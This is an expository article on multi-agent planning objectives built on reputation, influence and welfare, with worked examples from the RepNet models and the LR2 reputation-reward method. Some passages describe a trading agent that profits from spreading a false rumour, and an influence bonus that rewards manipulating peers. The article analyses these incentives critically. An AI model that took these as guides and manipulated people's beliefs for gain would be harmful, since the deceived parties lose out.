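# Agents that optimise their impact on one another: objectives built on reputation and influence

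## What can it mean for one agent to have an impact on another?

In the theory of sequential decision-making, an agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to pursue an objective. Usually, the designer assigns a numerical reward to each action in each situation, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward over time. Other agents matter to it only through their effect on that reward. Some researchers have written objectives that refer to other agents directly. An agent with such an objective may seek good treatment from other agents, or try to change what they do, shape what they believe, or leave them better off. The word "impact" covers all of these aims, but agents that pursue different ones can behave very differently.

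The example throughout is a small grain market. A is a buyer, B is a seller who may accept or refuse A's offers, and C is a third trader who watches the other two and also buys and sells. Maoujoud and Rens (2020), in *Reputation-driven Decision-making in Networks of Stochastic Agents*, ran trading experiments with nearly the same roles. In one of them, the buyer could also do the seller a good deed before making an offer, to try to improve the seller's opinion of it.

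### States, rewards and more than one agent

A state describes everything about the situation that is relevant to predicting what comes next. For a single trade, Maoujoud and Rens use four states: no offer yet, an offer on the table, offer accepted, and offer refused. An action moves the world from one state to another, often only with some probability. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Together with the rewards, these make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting alone. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

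The agent does not simply go for the largest reward of the moment. It maximises the expected value of the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end, and it makes the agent prefer earlier rewards to later ones. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward at the present step.

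An agent's patience matters a good deal when reputation is involved, because earning a good reputation requires a sacrifice now and brings benefits later. In an invented example, a good deed reduces A's reward by 0.1 immediately and raises the probability that B accepts A's offer, two steps later, from 0.3 to 0.6. If an accepted offer is worth 0.5 to A, the deed adds 0.15 to A's expected reward at that later step. Discounted to the present, this gain is worth about 0.12 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and about 0.07 when γ is 0.7. A therefore does the deed only if it is the more patient agent, even though it knows the same things about B in both cases.

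Often A cannot see the whole state, such as whether B's barn is full. The model then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which A keeps a belief state that assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and revises it by Bayes' rule after every observation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one report of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. This belief state contains only A's beliefs about the world. B's beliefs about A are separate, and an ordinary model of A's decision need not represent them.

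When B and C make their own choices, the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán replaces the single action with a joint action, which has one component from each agent, and the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each agent. If only one agent remains, the game is again a Markov decision process.

Those two changes are enough to make A's prospects depend on other agents' policies. B decides whether an offer leads to a sale, so the probabilities A must plan with depend on B's policy. Murphy points out that when the others keep changing their policies, each agent faces a changing environment, even if the rules of the game stay the same. A can treat a seller with a fixed habit as part of a stable environment, but not a seller who learns from A's behaviour.

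So even a buyer rewarded only for getting grain has reason to care what B and C do, and it may flatter or mislead them if that gets it grain. The objectives that concern us differ from this one in what they reward, and there are at least three possibilities.

### Three things called impact

Impact received is the benefit or harm that reaches A, whoever caused it. For example, A gains when B sells to it and loses when C outbids it. A need not have done anything to cause the impact. If B cuts its price for everybody after a good harvest, A receives a positive impact.

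Influence is a change that agent A causes in a peer's actions or beliefs, where a peer is any agent whose actions, beliefs or welfare A can affect. To measure it, we compare what the peer did or believed with what it would have done or believed had A acted otherwise. Influence can be large or small, but its definition does not depend on whether the change is good or bad for the peer.

Welfare impact is a change that A causes in how well a peer fares or in what the peer can do. The sign of the change matters most here, and it depends on whether the change helps or harms B or C, not A.

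These kinds of impact can differ for a single act. Suppose A falsely tells C that B's grain is damp, and this lowers the probability that C buys from B from 0.8 to 0.1. A's influence on C is large. If the sale would have been worth 0.5 to each side, B and C each lose 0.35 in expectation, so the welfare impact is negative. The impact that A receives at that step is zero, because neither B nor C has yet done anything to A.

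The value does not stay at zero. Suppose that B, left with unsold grain, now accepts A's offer two steps later with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. The good deed produced the same improvement, worth 0.12 to the patient buyer, but the rumour cost nothing. If A counts only what it receives, it ranks the slander (0.12) above the good deed (0.02 after its cost). The prospect that B or C finds out and treats A worse from then on could reverse the order, but the harm to them is not itself part of the sum.

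One agent can also improve another's welfare without influencing it. Suppose A clears the rats out of B's barn before B knows there are any. B keeps more of its grain, but its opinion of A and its choices don't change, and A loses a night's sleep without gaining anything in return.

RepNet, the family of planning models to which Maoujoud and Rens's work belongs, has an impact function that helps to distinguish the impact an agent receives from the impact it causes. For each ordered pair of agents, and for each state and action, the function gives a number from -1 to 1 for the impact of one agent's action on the other. Maoujoud and Rens liken it to the reward function of a Markov decision process. One can picture the numbers as a grid in which agent A's row holds every agent's impact on A, and A's column holds A's impact on every agent. An agent that maximises impact received adds up its row,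 and an agent that cares for its peers would consider the numbers in its column.

The grid records what an action does to those who undergo it, not why anybody chose it, so it leaves out influence. For a related reason, an agent's column is an imperfect record of its welfare impact, which in the full sense includes what the agent brings about through other people. Suppose C declines to buy from B because of A's rumour. C's action costs B the sale, so the harm goes in C's column unless the designer enters a separate harm for the rumour itself.

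### Which way "perceived impact" points

Perceived impact is a form of impact that an agent receives. The phrase comes from the first RepNet paper, *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network* (Rens, Nayak and Meyer, 2018), which defines the "total perceived impact on g by the network", where g is the planning agent. The paper measures an agent's advancement by the total impact on that agent. In the 2020 version, the quantity is again an impact on the agent itself, made up of what its own action does to it and what it expects the others to do to it.

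The RepNet papers use "perceive" in roughly the sense of "undergo". When Maoujoud and Rens describe how the dealings between two agents shape the opinion one has of the other, they distinguish the impact an agent has on its partner from the impact it perceives from its partner. The wording is easy to misread, because in everyday English people who want to maximise their perceived impact want others to see that they make a difference, and a title about maximising expected impact is compatible with that reading. "Perceive" also carries a hint of estimation, which is apt because A cannot know in advance what B and C will do. It therefore uses an action distribution, its estimate of how likely each of them is to take each action in a given state.

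If we mistake the direction of the impact an agent maximises, we will expect the wrong behaviour from it. Suppose B accepts every reasonable offer from anyone, whatever they have done. If A maximises impact received, B is the ideal seller, and A has no motive to be liked by B or to change B in any way. If A maximises influence, B is of almost no use to it, because nothing A does changes B's answer. A would then do better with an undecided seller, and would gain as much from talking that seller out of a good trade as from talking it into one. If A maximises the welfare of its peers, it would consider what B gets from the trade, which an agent with either of the other objectives need not do.

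RepNet does use influence, but as a means to an end. Rens and colleagues describe their algorithm as looking several steps ahead for actions that will influence the agent's reputation, so that the network's impact on the agent is as favourable as possible. Reputation here is a summary of a group's opinions of one agent. The buyer in the example does its good deed to get better treatment from B, and B's better opinion of A is worth having only as far as it leads to that treatment.

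Other designers have rewarded influence itself. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) give an agent a bonus, on top of its reward from the environment, when its action changes what other agents are likely to do. They reason that coordination arguably requires influence, since two agents who manipulate an object together must respond to each other's movements. They concede that an agent may also be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. A's rumour about the damp grain is an example, and the bonus, taken alone, would reward it.

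A bonus of this kind counts actions, but an agent's beliefs can change without its actions changing. If C had no money to buy grain anyway, the rumour changes C's opinion of B but not what C does. To account for that change, A's objective has to refer to C's belief directly. Rens and colleagues mention an older framework that allows this, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. In it, an agent's reward function can express preferences over its models of other agents as well as over physical states, so A could value C's low opinion of B for its own sake.

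The objectives also differ in whose estimate they rest on. This matters because an agent can gain from an error in its own estimate without anything improving in the world. RepNet relies on the agent's forecast of its peers. The influence bonus needs the peers' actual policies or the agent's learned model of them. Welfare is harder to measure. Jaques and colleagues note that earlier work on social motivation often either wrote rewards by hand for one environment or let agents see the rewards that others obtained. A trader in a real market seldom has access to other traders' rewards.

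The table sets the objectives side by side, from A's point of view.

| Objective | What it counts | Does the sign matter? | Whose estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | A fixed number for each state and action | Yes, for A | None in the reward itself: the designer sets it |
| Perceived impact (RepNet) | Benefit or harm to A, from its own action and from what B and C are likely to do | Yes, for A | A's forecast of what B and C will do |
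| Influence reward | How far A's action changes what B and C do | No | B's and C's actual policies, or A's learned model of them |
| Belief-dependent objective | What B or C believes, for instance about A | Depends on which beliefs the designer rewards | A's model of their beliefs |
| Welfare objective | How B and C fare, or what they are able to do, because of A | Yes, for B and C | Their own rewards if A can see them, otherwise a substitute chosen by A or its designer |

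## What does an agent maximise when it maximises perceived impact?

A RepNet agent maximises the discounted sum of the impacts it expects to receive over the steps of its plan. Each term depends on what the agent thinks its peers tend to do, and later terms can also depend on how it thinks they regard it. Rens and colleagues published the first version of the model in 2018, and Maoujoud and Rens revised it in 2020. Working through the revised equations by hand shows some consequences that are easy to miss.

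### The first model and its repair

The 2018 version, RepNet-POMDP, extends the partially observable Markov decision process to a network of agents. All agents know who belongs to the network, which states and actions are possible, and how much impact each action has. Each agent relies on its own beliefs about how its actions change the world, what its neighbours tend to do, what every agent thinks of every other, and which state each agent is in. In each round, all agents act simultaneously, and their actions take effect before the next round begins.

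The impact of an action depends on the states of both parties. In an example from Rens and colleagues, a push has more impact when the pusher has plenty of energy and the person pushed has little. They also distinguish directed actions, which an agent aims at a particular peer, from undirected ones. The outcome of a directed action depends on the actor's reputation. In one of their examples, an attempt to trade succeeds with probability 0.1 when the actor's reputation is -0.6 and 0.9 when it is 0.6.

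Planning in this model is expensive. An agent that looks k steps ahead has to consider every sequence of its own actions and observations, and at each point it must revise its estimates of every peer's state, habits and opinions. With |A| actions, |Ω| observations, |S| states and |G| agents, the cost for one agent grows as

$$O\big(|A|^{k+1}\,|\Omega|^{k}\,|S|^{2}\,|G|\,(|A|+|G|)\big)$$

The corresponding bound for a single agent in an ordinary partially observable process is O(|A|^k |Ω|^k |S|²). Rens and colleagues put the difference at a factor of |A|(|A|+|G|), but dividing one bound by the other leaves a further factor of |G|. With five actions and three agents, the RepNet planner therefore needs roughly 120 times as much computation, rather than the 40 times their formula gives. The exponent k is a bigger problem, though ordinary planning has it too. With five actions and four observations,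 each further step of look-ahead multiplies the work by 20. The 2018 paper describes its algorithm as "highly intractable" and came without a working implementation.

Maoujoud and Rens made three main changes. They assumed that every agent can see the state of the world, which removes the belief states. They replaced exact planning with a search to a fixed depth, which the agent repeats after every action. They also corrected what they describe as mathematical inconsistencies. They do not list these, but two likely ones can be found by comparing the formulas. The 2018 paper uses the same symbol for h's image of i in one place and for i's image of h in another. It also includes an agent's image of itself in the agent's reputation in its own eyes, which the 2020 version leaves out.

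### The impact A expects in one step

In the revised model, RepNet-MDP, I(g, h, s, a) is the impact on agent g when agent h performs action a in state s. It lies between -1 and 1. The action distribution AD(h, s)(a) is A's estimate of the probability that h performs a in s. With n agents in the network, A's perceived impact in state s, if it performs action a, is

$$PI(s, AD, a) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\, I(A,A,s,a) + \sum_{h \neq A}\sum_{a'} AD(h,s)(a')\, I(A,h,s,a') \Big]$$

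The first term in the brackets is the self-impact, the direct effect of A's action on A. The double sum is the network term, which adds up the impact on A of each action each peer could take, weighted by the probability that the peer takes it. Dividing by n keeps the result between -1 and 1 and doesn't change which plan is best, because it scales every plan equally.

Suppose that A has made B an offer and is waiting for the answer, with no other agent in the market. Waiting has no impact on A, acceptance has an impact of 0.8, and refusal has an impact of −0.2. If A expects B to accept with probability 0.25, the network term is 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the perceived impact is half of that, 0.025. If A expects acceptance with probability 0.75, the perceived impact is 0.275, which is eleven times as large, even though only A's estimate of how likely B is to accept has changed.

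The break-even point is an acceptance probability of 0.2. Below it, A expects to be worse off for having an offer on the table.

### How A learns what its peers tend to do

A revises its estimate of B's habits by Bayes' rule. When the world moves from state s to state s', A raises the probability of those actions by B that could have produced the move and lowers the others:

$$AD'(B,s)(a) = \frac{T(B,s,a,s',r_B)\,AD(B,s)(a) + \eta}{\sum_{a'}\big[\,T(B,s,a',s',r_B)\,AD(B,s)(a') + \eta\,\big]}$$

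Here T is the probability that B's action a leads from s to s', and r_B is B's reputation, which matters only for some actions. The small constant η is a smoothing term. Maoujoud and Rens needed it because, in their trading example, a refusal always leads to the "refused" state and an acceptance never does. Without smoothing, a single refusal lowers the expected probability of acceptance to 0, where it stays, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability and any multiple of 0 is 0.

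With two possible actions, a prior of 0.5 and Maoujoud and Rens's η of 0.1, one refusal lowers the expected acceptance to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. That is below the break-even point of 0.2, so a buyer who plans no further than B's answer would now leave B alone, although the estimate can recover.

Smoothing also shortens the agent's memory. In this two-action case, B's latest answer outweighs any number of earlier ones. The estimate never falls below about 0.09, however many times B refuses, and one acceptance then raises it to 0.66. The swing is smaller when B has more actions, because the formula adds η to each. With five actions, three of which could not have produced either answer, the same acceptance raises the estimate from 0.09 to 0.32. How quickly the estimate recovers after refusals therefore depends on both η, which Maoujoud and Rens introduced to avoid zeros, and the number of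 actions the designer lists.

### How A estimates what the others think

A also keeps an image for every ordered pair of agents, a number from -1 to 1 for what one agent thinks of another. These are A's own guesses, and B may in fact think something quite different. To revise its guess at i's image of h, A first computes an expected total impact:

$$ETI(h,i,s,AD) = \sum_{a}\big[\,\delta\, AD(i,s)(a)\, I(h,i,s,a) + (1-\delta)\, AD(h,s)(a)\, I(i,h,s,a)\,\big]$$

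The first part is how i can be expected to treat h, and the second is how h can be expected to treat i. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. For B's image of A, when δ is 0, only A's treatment of B counts, so A earns B's good opinion by treating B well. When δ is 1, only B's treatment of A counts, so A in effect infers B's opinion from B's conduct. For example, a seller who treats A well presumably thinks well of A.

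The choice of δ can change the sign of the total. Suppose A's expected impact on B is 0.4 and B's expected impact on A is -0.2. With δ at 0.25, the total is 0.25, so A concludes that B's opinion of it is improving. With δ at 0.75, the total is -0.05, so A concludes that B's opinion of it is getting worse.

The same δ applies to every pair, which has an odd result for A's own image of B. There, δ weights how A treats B, so as δ approaches 1, A comes to think well of the traders it treats well, whatever they do in return. Inferring opinions from conduct makes sense for other traders' opinions, which A cannot see, but A has no need to infer its own.

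The expected total impact, written i below, then moves the old image v to a new one:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + i - |i|\,v$$

The change is i(1 − v) when the impact is positive and i(1 + v) when it is negative. A positive impact therefore moves an image a fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and a negative impact moves it a fraction of the distance to -1. An image that starts at 0 goes to 0.5 after one impact of 0.5 and to 0.75 after a second. A single impact of -0.5 then brings it down to -0.125. The negative impact outweighs both positive ones because it covers half of a distance of 1.75, while they covered half of 1 and half of 0.5.

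Rens and colleagues introduced this rule as the "difference update", with a learning rate α that multiplies each change. They compared it with a "saturation update", which adds α times the impact and stops at 1 or -1. Under their formulas, an agent with the difference update earns a high image more slowly but also loses it faster, although they argue that an image built up this way better withstands an occasional act out of character. For example, if an agent with an image of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5 does the worst possible thing twice, its image falls to 0.5 and then to 0 under the saturation update, but to 0 and then to -0.5 under the difference update.

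The 2020 version of the rule has no learning rate, which is equivalent to setting α to 1. With α at 0.5, the two good turns and one bad turn would have left the image slightly positive, at 0.08.

### From images to reputation, and from reputation to forecasts

An agent's reputation, as A computes it, is an average of the images that the others hold of that agent, each weighted by A's image of the one who holds it:

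$$REP(h) = \frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{i \in G'} Img(h,i)\times Img(i,A)$$

Img(h, i) is i's image of h, and every agent's image of itself counts as 1. G' is the set of all agents, but A excludes itself when it computes its own reputation. With B and C in the market, A's reputation is therefore the average of two products: B's image of A times A's image of B, and C's image of A times A's image of C.

A reputation of 0 may belong to a newcomer nobody has an opinion about yet, or to a well-known trader with as many critics as admirers, and Rens and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish between them. They also concede that a single reputation number for all situations suits only very narrow domains. For example, a trader who delivers good grain may still be bad at paying for what they buy.

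Reputation affects perceived impact only by changing A's forecast of what happens next, and does not appear in the formula itself. Maoujoud and Rens distinguish two kinds of transition. An objective transition follows the actual rules of the environment. If A makes an offer, there is now an offer on the table, whatever anyone thinks of A. A subjective transition is A's own estimate of where the world is likely to go, given A's reputation. In the trading example, A uses one while it waits for an answer. Waiting by itself neither produces nor prevents a sale, but A treats it as leading to "accepted" or "refused" with probabilities that depend on its reputation. The designer writes these probabilities by hand. A uses the subjective transition only for planning, and B decides the outcome when A actually waits.

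B's answer therefore enters A's calculation in two places. The action distribution gives the probability that B accepts, which determines the impact A expects while the offer is pending. The subjective transition gives the probability that the world moves to "accepted", which determines what A expects afterwards. These two probabilities can differ under the equations. For example, A may think B accepts only 25% of the time, and so expect almost nothing from the answer, while its excellent reputation makes the "accepted" state 90% likely.

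A better reputation therefore does not raise the impact A expects from the answer it is waiting for. It helps A only if something good follows from being in the "accepted" state. For example, the designer might give A a positive impact for having the grain in the next step. A less obvious route is through A's own planning. When A imagines an acceptance, it updates its estimate of B's habits as if the acceptance had happened, and so expects later offers in that branch of the plan to go better.

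### The value of a plan

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the value of a situation depends on the state of the world and the number of steps left. A RepNet agent's prospects also depend on its peers' habits and on everyone's opinions, so Maoujoud and Rens combine the three into an epistemic state θ = ⟨s, AD, Img⟩. Its value with k steps to go is

$$V(\theta,k) = \max_{a}\Big\{ PI(s,AD,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(A,s,a,s',r_A)\, V(\theta',k-1) \Big\}$$

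and with one step to go it is simply the largest perceived impact available:

$$V(\theta,1) = \max_{a}\, PI(s,AD,a)$$

Here T is the objective or subjective transition, depending on the action, and r_A is A's reputation in its own eyes. The new epistemic state θ' contains the next state of the world, the revised action distribution and the revised images. Otherwise, the equation has the same form as that of an ordinary decision process, with perceived impact in place of the reward.

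A chooses an action by building a tree from its current epistemic state. The tree branches on each possible action and then on each state that might follow. At every new node, A revises its estimates of habits and images as if it had reached that state. It scores the last nodes by the perceived impact of the best action, passes these values back to the root with the usual discounting, and performs the action with the highest value. It then observes the new state and plans again. With five actions and four states, the tree has 20 branches per step and 8,000 end nodes at a depth of three. That is manageable for a toy market, but Maoujoud and Rens leave open whether the approach would scale to realistic problems.

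### How far ahead must A look before its reputation matters?

The following is an interpretation of the equations, not a result from either paper. It depends on which quantities contain A's current action.

An agent A that looks only one step ahead maximises only its self-impact, even though its perceived impact also includes a network term. That term reflects what B and C are likely to do at this step, given the state and A's estimate of their habits. Both are already settled when A chooses, so the network term is the same for every option. If a good deed has a self-impact of -0.1 and waiting has a self-impact of 0, A waits, whether B is about to do A a great favour or a great injury.

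When A looks one step further, its peers begin to matter to its choice, because its action helps determine the next state and B's behaviour depends on that state. With acceptance worth 0.8 and refusal -0.2 as before, an expected acceptance of 0.75 and a discount factor of 0.7, the prospect of B's answer adds about 0.19 to the value of making an offer. This is influence in the ordinary sense, since B can't accept an offer that A hasn't made, but it doesn't require reputation. A would have the same kind of reason to act if B were a vending machine that responds only when someone inserts a coin.

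A's action takes longer to affect reputation, because the image update does not include A's current action either. The update uses the expected impacts in the present state, given the present action distribution, so the images at the next step will be the same whatever A does now. A's action can affect only the update after that, through the state it has led to and what A has learned in the meantime. The table traces A's first action through the plan.

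| Transition in the plan | Images behind A's reputation | Can the first action have changed them? |
|---|---|---|
| First | The present images | No |
| Second | Updated from the present state and habits | No |
| Third | Updated from the state that the first action led to | Yes |

A planned gain in reputation can therefore affect a transition only from the third step onward, and its benefit comes from the perceived impact of the state that follows. Maoujoud and Rens used a look-ahead of three in all their trading experiments, the smallest depth at which A could have any reason to work on its reputation.

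With their discount factor of 0.7, an impact three steps away counts for only 0.343 of its size. Suppose A loses 0.1 now by doing a good deed, and the "accepted" state is worth 0.8 more to A than the "refused" state. The deed is then worthwhile only if it raises the probability of acceptance by at least 0.36. With a discount factor of 0.9, an increase of 0.17 would be enough. A designer who wants agents to care about their reputation can't rely on the reputation formula alone, because a short horizon or a low discount factor makes the formula irrelevant to what they do.

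The image update depends on what A can be expected to do in a given state, not on what A has just done. If A clears the rats out of B's barn, B's image of A improves only if the deed leads to a state in which the two treat each other better, or if it changes A's record of its own habits and the market later returns to a state where those habits count. A designer who wants a particular kindness to count would have to add a state such as "deed done" and assign suitable impacts to it.

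### When an enemy's dislike improves one's reputation

In the reputation formula, A multiplies each agent's opinion of B by its own image of that agent. If A thinks well of C, C's good opinion of B raises B's reputation and C's bad opinion lowers it. If A thinks badly of C, these effects reverse. For example, if A's image of C and C's image of B are both -0.5, the product is 0.25, so C's dislike raises B's reputation. If A has no view of C, C's opinion has no effect.

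Rens and colleagues justify the reversal by treating an agent with a negative image as "purposefully misleading". If C reliably misleads people, A does well to assume the opposite of what C says. Maoujoud and Rens argue more cautiously that a bad opinion from a bad source shouldn't count as evidence of a bad reputation. That is a reason to ignore the opinion, but it doesn't by itself justify counting it in B's favour, as the formula does.

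The problem is older than RepNet. In *A novel approach to propagating distrust*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010) distinguish several reasons for distrusting someone's recommendations. In a two-sided dispute, a person on the other side is a useful guide, since one can believe the opposite of what they say. A careless person is uninformative. A self-serving person is worse, because if they know their advice will be reversed, they can choose it accordingly. The product rule suits the first case. In a market divided between two hostile guilds, A could reasonably look for partners among those whom the other guild dislikes. But A learns very little about anyone from a trader who thinks poorly of everybody.

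Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, compared ways of handling distrust on data from Epinions, a website where users reviewed products and marked one another as trusted or distrusted. They tested each of 81 schemes in 3,250 trials, hiding one mark at a time and predicting it from the rest. The best scheme ignored the judgments of distrusted users. It was wrong in 6.4% of trials, and in 14.7% of a subset split evenly between trust and distrust. With the other settings unchanged, a scheme that multiplied distrust along the chain was wrong in 7.9% and 18.0%. This product rule did better under some other settings, so the result is modest evidence against it. It also concerns whom reviewers say they trust, which is quite different from how a trader will treat its partners.

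The reversal is harder to justify in RepNet than in these recommendation systems, because RepNet's agents do not recommend anyone. Rens and colleagues note that all information about reputation comes from observation, not direct communication. A infers C's opinion of B from how the two treat each other. If C is known for treating people badly and now treats B badly, the simplest explanation is that C is behaving as usual. A learns nothing about B's merits from this, but the formula gives B credit for it.

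The rule most distorts A's estimate of its own standing. Suppose that A's image of B is 0.5, B's image of A is -0.2, and C is a stranger. A's reputation in its own eyes is then -0.05. C then treats A badly until A's image of C is -0.8 and A believes that C's image of it is also -0.8. The product of these two images is 0.64, so A's reputation rises to 0.27, even though B likes A no better than before and C likes it much less. If we interpolate linearly between the two probabilities in Rens and colleagues' trading example, A's forecast that its next offer will succeed rises from 0.47 to 0.68. A rival who understood the rule could pick a quarrel with A to make it overconfident, so that it wastes its offers.

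Borgs and colleagues avoid this kind of exploitation by never letting anyone's trust score fall below zero. Their system excludes people with a net negative score, along with all their opinions. RepNet could do the equivalent by replacing a negative image of the opinion-holder with 0. A's reputation would then stay at -0.05 despite C's hostility. However, A could no longer learn anything from a reliable opponent, a loss that Borgs and colleagues accept in their system.

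Even that change would not give A a good forecast of how C will treat it. The reliability of C's opinions matters when A decides how far to believe C about B, but to predict whether C will accept its offer, A needs to know what C thinks of it, fairly or not. Rens and colleagues recognise this when they introduce directed actions, whose outcome depends on how the recipient sees the actor. But they calculate the actor's reputation as a weighted average over the whole network. If B's image of A is 0.8, C's is -0.8, and A thinks equally well of both, A's reputation is 0, and A expects the same reception from B as from C. Using the recipient's own image of A would remove this difficulty, at least in dealings with a single peer.

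More recent models let the agents learn how to assign reputations instead of fixing the rule in advance. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each agent learns to rate its neighbours, taking into account its own effect on them, and an agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives. The agents in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) keep private scores between -1 and 1, as RepNet agents do, but they share these scores with their neighbours and learn the rule for updating them alongside their policy. Agents that learn the rule can drop a sign reversal that works against them, but it is harder to predict which rule they will learn.

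According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the 2025 method also rescales the environment's reward by the agent's reputation, so the same outcome is worth more to an agent with a better reputation. A RepNet agent instead values an outcome the same regardless of its own reputation, and only expects a better reputation to make good outcomes more likely.

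## How do agents behave when their reputation enters the objective?

Researchers have tested RepNet and more recent systems in simulation. Some of the newer systems build reputation into the reward, while others leave the reward unchanged and let agents learn how a reputation is useful. The RepNet trials are by far the smallest.

### The RepNet trading tests

Maoujoud and Rens first put the buyer, A, in a market with a single seller, B. On a fixed schedule, B refused every offer for 20 steps, accepted every offer for the next 60, and refused every offer for the last 20. A looked three steps ahead, with smoothing of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.7. It could also do B a good deed first. In one version of the test, A's reputation had no effect on its plans. In the other, A assumed that B was more likely to accept when A's reputation was good.

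Both versions of A adjusted to B's changes in behaviour. A soon made fewer offers in the first phase, hesitantly returned to trading in the second, and withdrew again in the third. According to Maoujoud and Rens, A adapted much faster when its plans took account of its reputation. Their explanation fits the first phase best, because A saw its own reputation as poor and this immediately made another offer look less promising. The same mechanism held A back in the second phase, because its reputation had to recover before it would trade regularly again.

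But B never responded to A's reputation, so A's assumption about B was false. The assumption could still help A, because A works out its reputation partly from how B treats it, so the reputation acted as a second record of B's recent answers. A buyer that reacted more strongly to each refusal might have done just as well. We cannot tell from this test whether an agent gets better treatment by looking after its reputation, because B would not have treated A any better. The reported measures also leave out how often A did the good deed, which is the behaviour one would most like to see from such an agent.

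In the second test, A, B and C could all buy from and sell to one another. For 33 steps, B refused A's offers and C accepted them, and A came to trade mostly with C. For the next 33 steps, B and C swapped roles, and A shifted its trade to B. In the last 33 steps, A only watched as B refused every offer from C and C accepted every offer from B. Maoujoud and Rens recorded the trades A would have chosen. B's reputation with A fell and C's rose, but A still preferred B.

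This happened for two reasons. A's forecast of whether an offer will succeed depends on A's reputation, not the recipient's. And A revises its estimate of how B answers A's offers only when B answers one. What A learned by watching therefore changed two numbers that its plans never used. Maoujoud and Rens propose making the forecast also depend on B's reputation, but they did not test the change. The designer would then have to write success probabilities for every combination of the two reputations.

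A may not have been wrong to prefer B. B had just accepted A's offers for 33 steps, while C had refused them, and B might have had a quarrel with C. With the proposed repair, A would have leaned towards C, the trader that had most recently turned it down. The test does show that A cannot use what it observes as a bystander, whether or not the observation should change its preference.

Maoujoud and Rens describe the experiments as a proof of concept, which is fair. They used one setting of each parameter, scripted every trader except A, wrote the reputation-dependent forecast by hand and reported the results as curves. They did not compare A with a simpler buyer, such as one that counts recent acceptances. The tests show that the equations can be implemented and that an agent using them can keep up with a partner whose behaviour changes, but they are weak evidence that reputation helps.

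### Reputation as a multiplier on the payoff

A separate line of research doesn't build on RepNet. Its agents learn by trial and error from their rewards, all at the same time, and its usual subject is the social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all of them do. One of its methods is LR2, short for "Learning with Reputation Reward", from *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. LR2 multiplies each agent's payoff by a factor that depends on its reputation P, a number from 0 to 1:

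$$\text{reward} = [\,\beta + (1-\beta)P\,] \times \text{payoff}$$

The weight β sets the share of its payoff that an agent keeps regardless of its reputation. At β = 0.5, an agent with the worst possible reputation keeps half its payoff and an agent with the best keeps all of it. At β = 1, reputation has no effect on the reward.

LR2 gives each agent a second policy that rates its neighbours, and trains that policy to serve the agent's own interests. A rating changes the neighbour's reward and so what the neighbour learns to do, which in turn affects the rater's payoff. The rater therefore has a reason to use ratings to steer its neighbours (a case of opponent shaping), but no direct reason to rate them accurately. To keep ratings from diverging, LR2 penalises an agent for disagreeing with others who rate the same neighbour. A small penalty led to more cooperation than no penalty or a large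 one.

The published formula for training the ratings is flawed because it adds up the differences between the agent's payoff from each neighbour and its average payoff per neighbour, and these differences always sum to zero. The implementation presumably uses each difference separately.

In the main experiments, 400 agents on a square grid each played against their four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators received 1 each and two defectors received 0. When only one agent cooperated, the defector received T and the cooperator received S. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other agent does. In a snowdrift game, cooperating is the better response to a defector, and in a stag hunt it is the better response to a cooperator. The table gives the share of cooperative choices after training. In the middle column, agents could see reputations and learned to assign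 them, but reputation did not affect their rewards.

| Game (T, S) | No reputation | Reputation visible only | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (1.1, -0.1) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (1.3, -0.3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift (1.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Snowdrift (1.3, 0.3) | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt (0.9, -0.1) | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag hunt (0.7, -0.3) | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

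In five of the six games, seeing reputations was almost enough by itself. The multiplier made a large difference only in the harder prisoner's dilemma, and a short calculation suggests why. In runs with T = 1.37 and S = -0.33, cooperators ended with an average reputation of about 0.75 and defectors with less than 0.1. At β = 0.5, an agent facing a cooperator then receives 0.875 for cooperating and at most 0.75 for defecting, so the multiplier removes the temptation to defect against cooperators. An agent facing a defector, however, still loses 0.29 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. The game has in effect become a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice only with other cooperators. This fits the pattern on the grid, where cooperators first lost ground, then survived in clusters and finally spread outwards from them.

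The calculation also fits LR2's sensitivity to β. With the same reputations and T = 1.37, the advantage of cooperating with a cooperator is at least 0.12 at β = 0.5 and 0.02 at β = 0.6, and it becomes a disadvantage at β = 0.7. In LR2's own tests, the cooperation rates at these three values of β were 0.92, 0.15 and 0.00.

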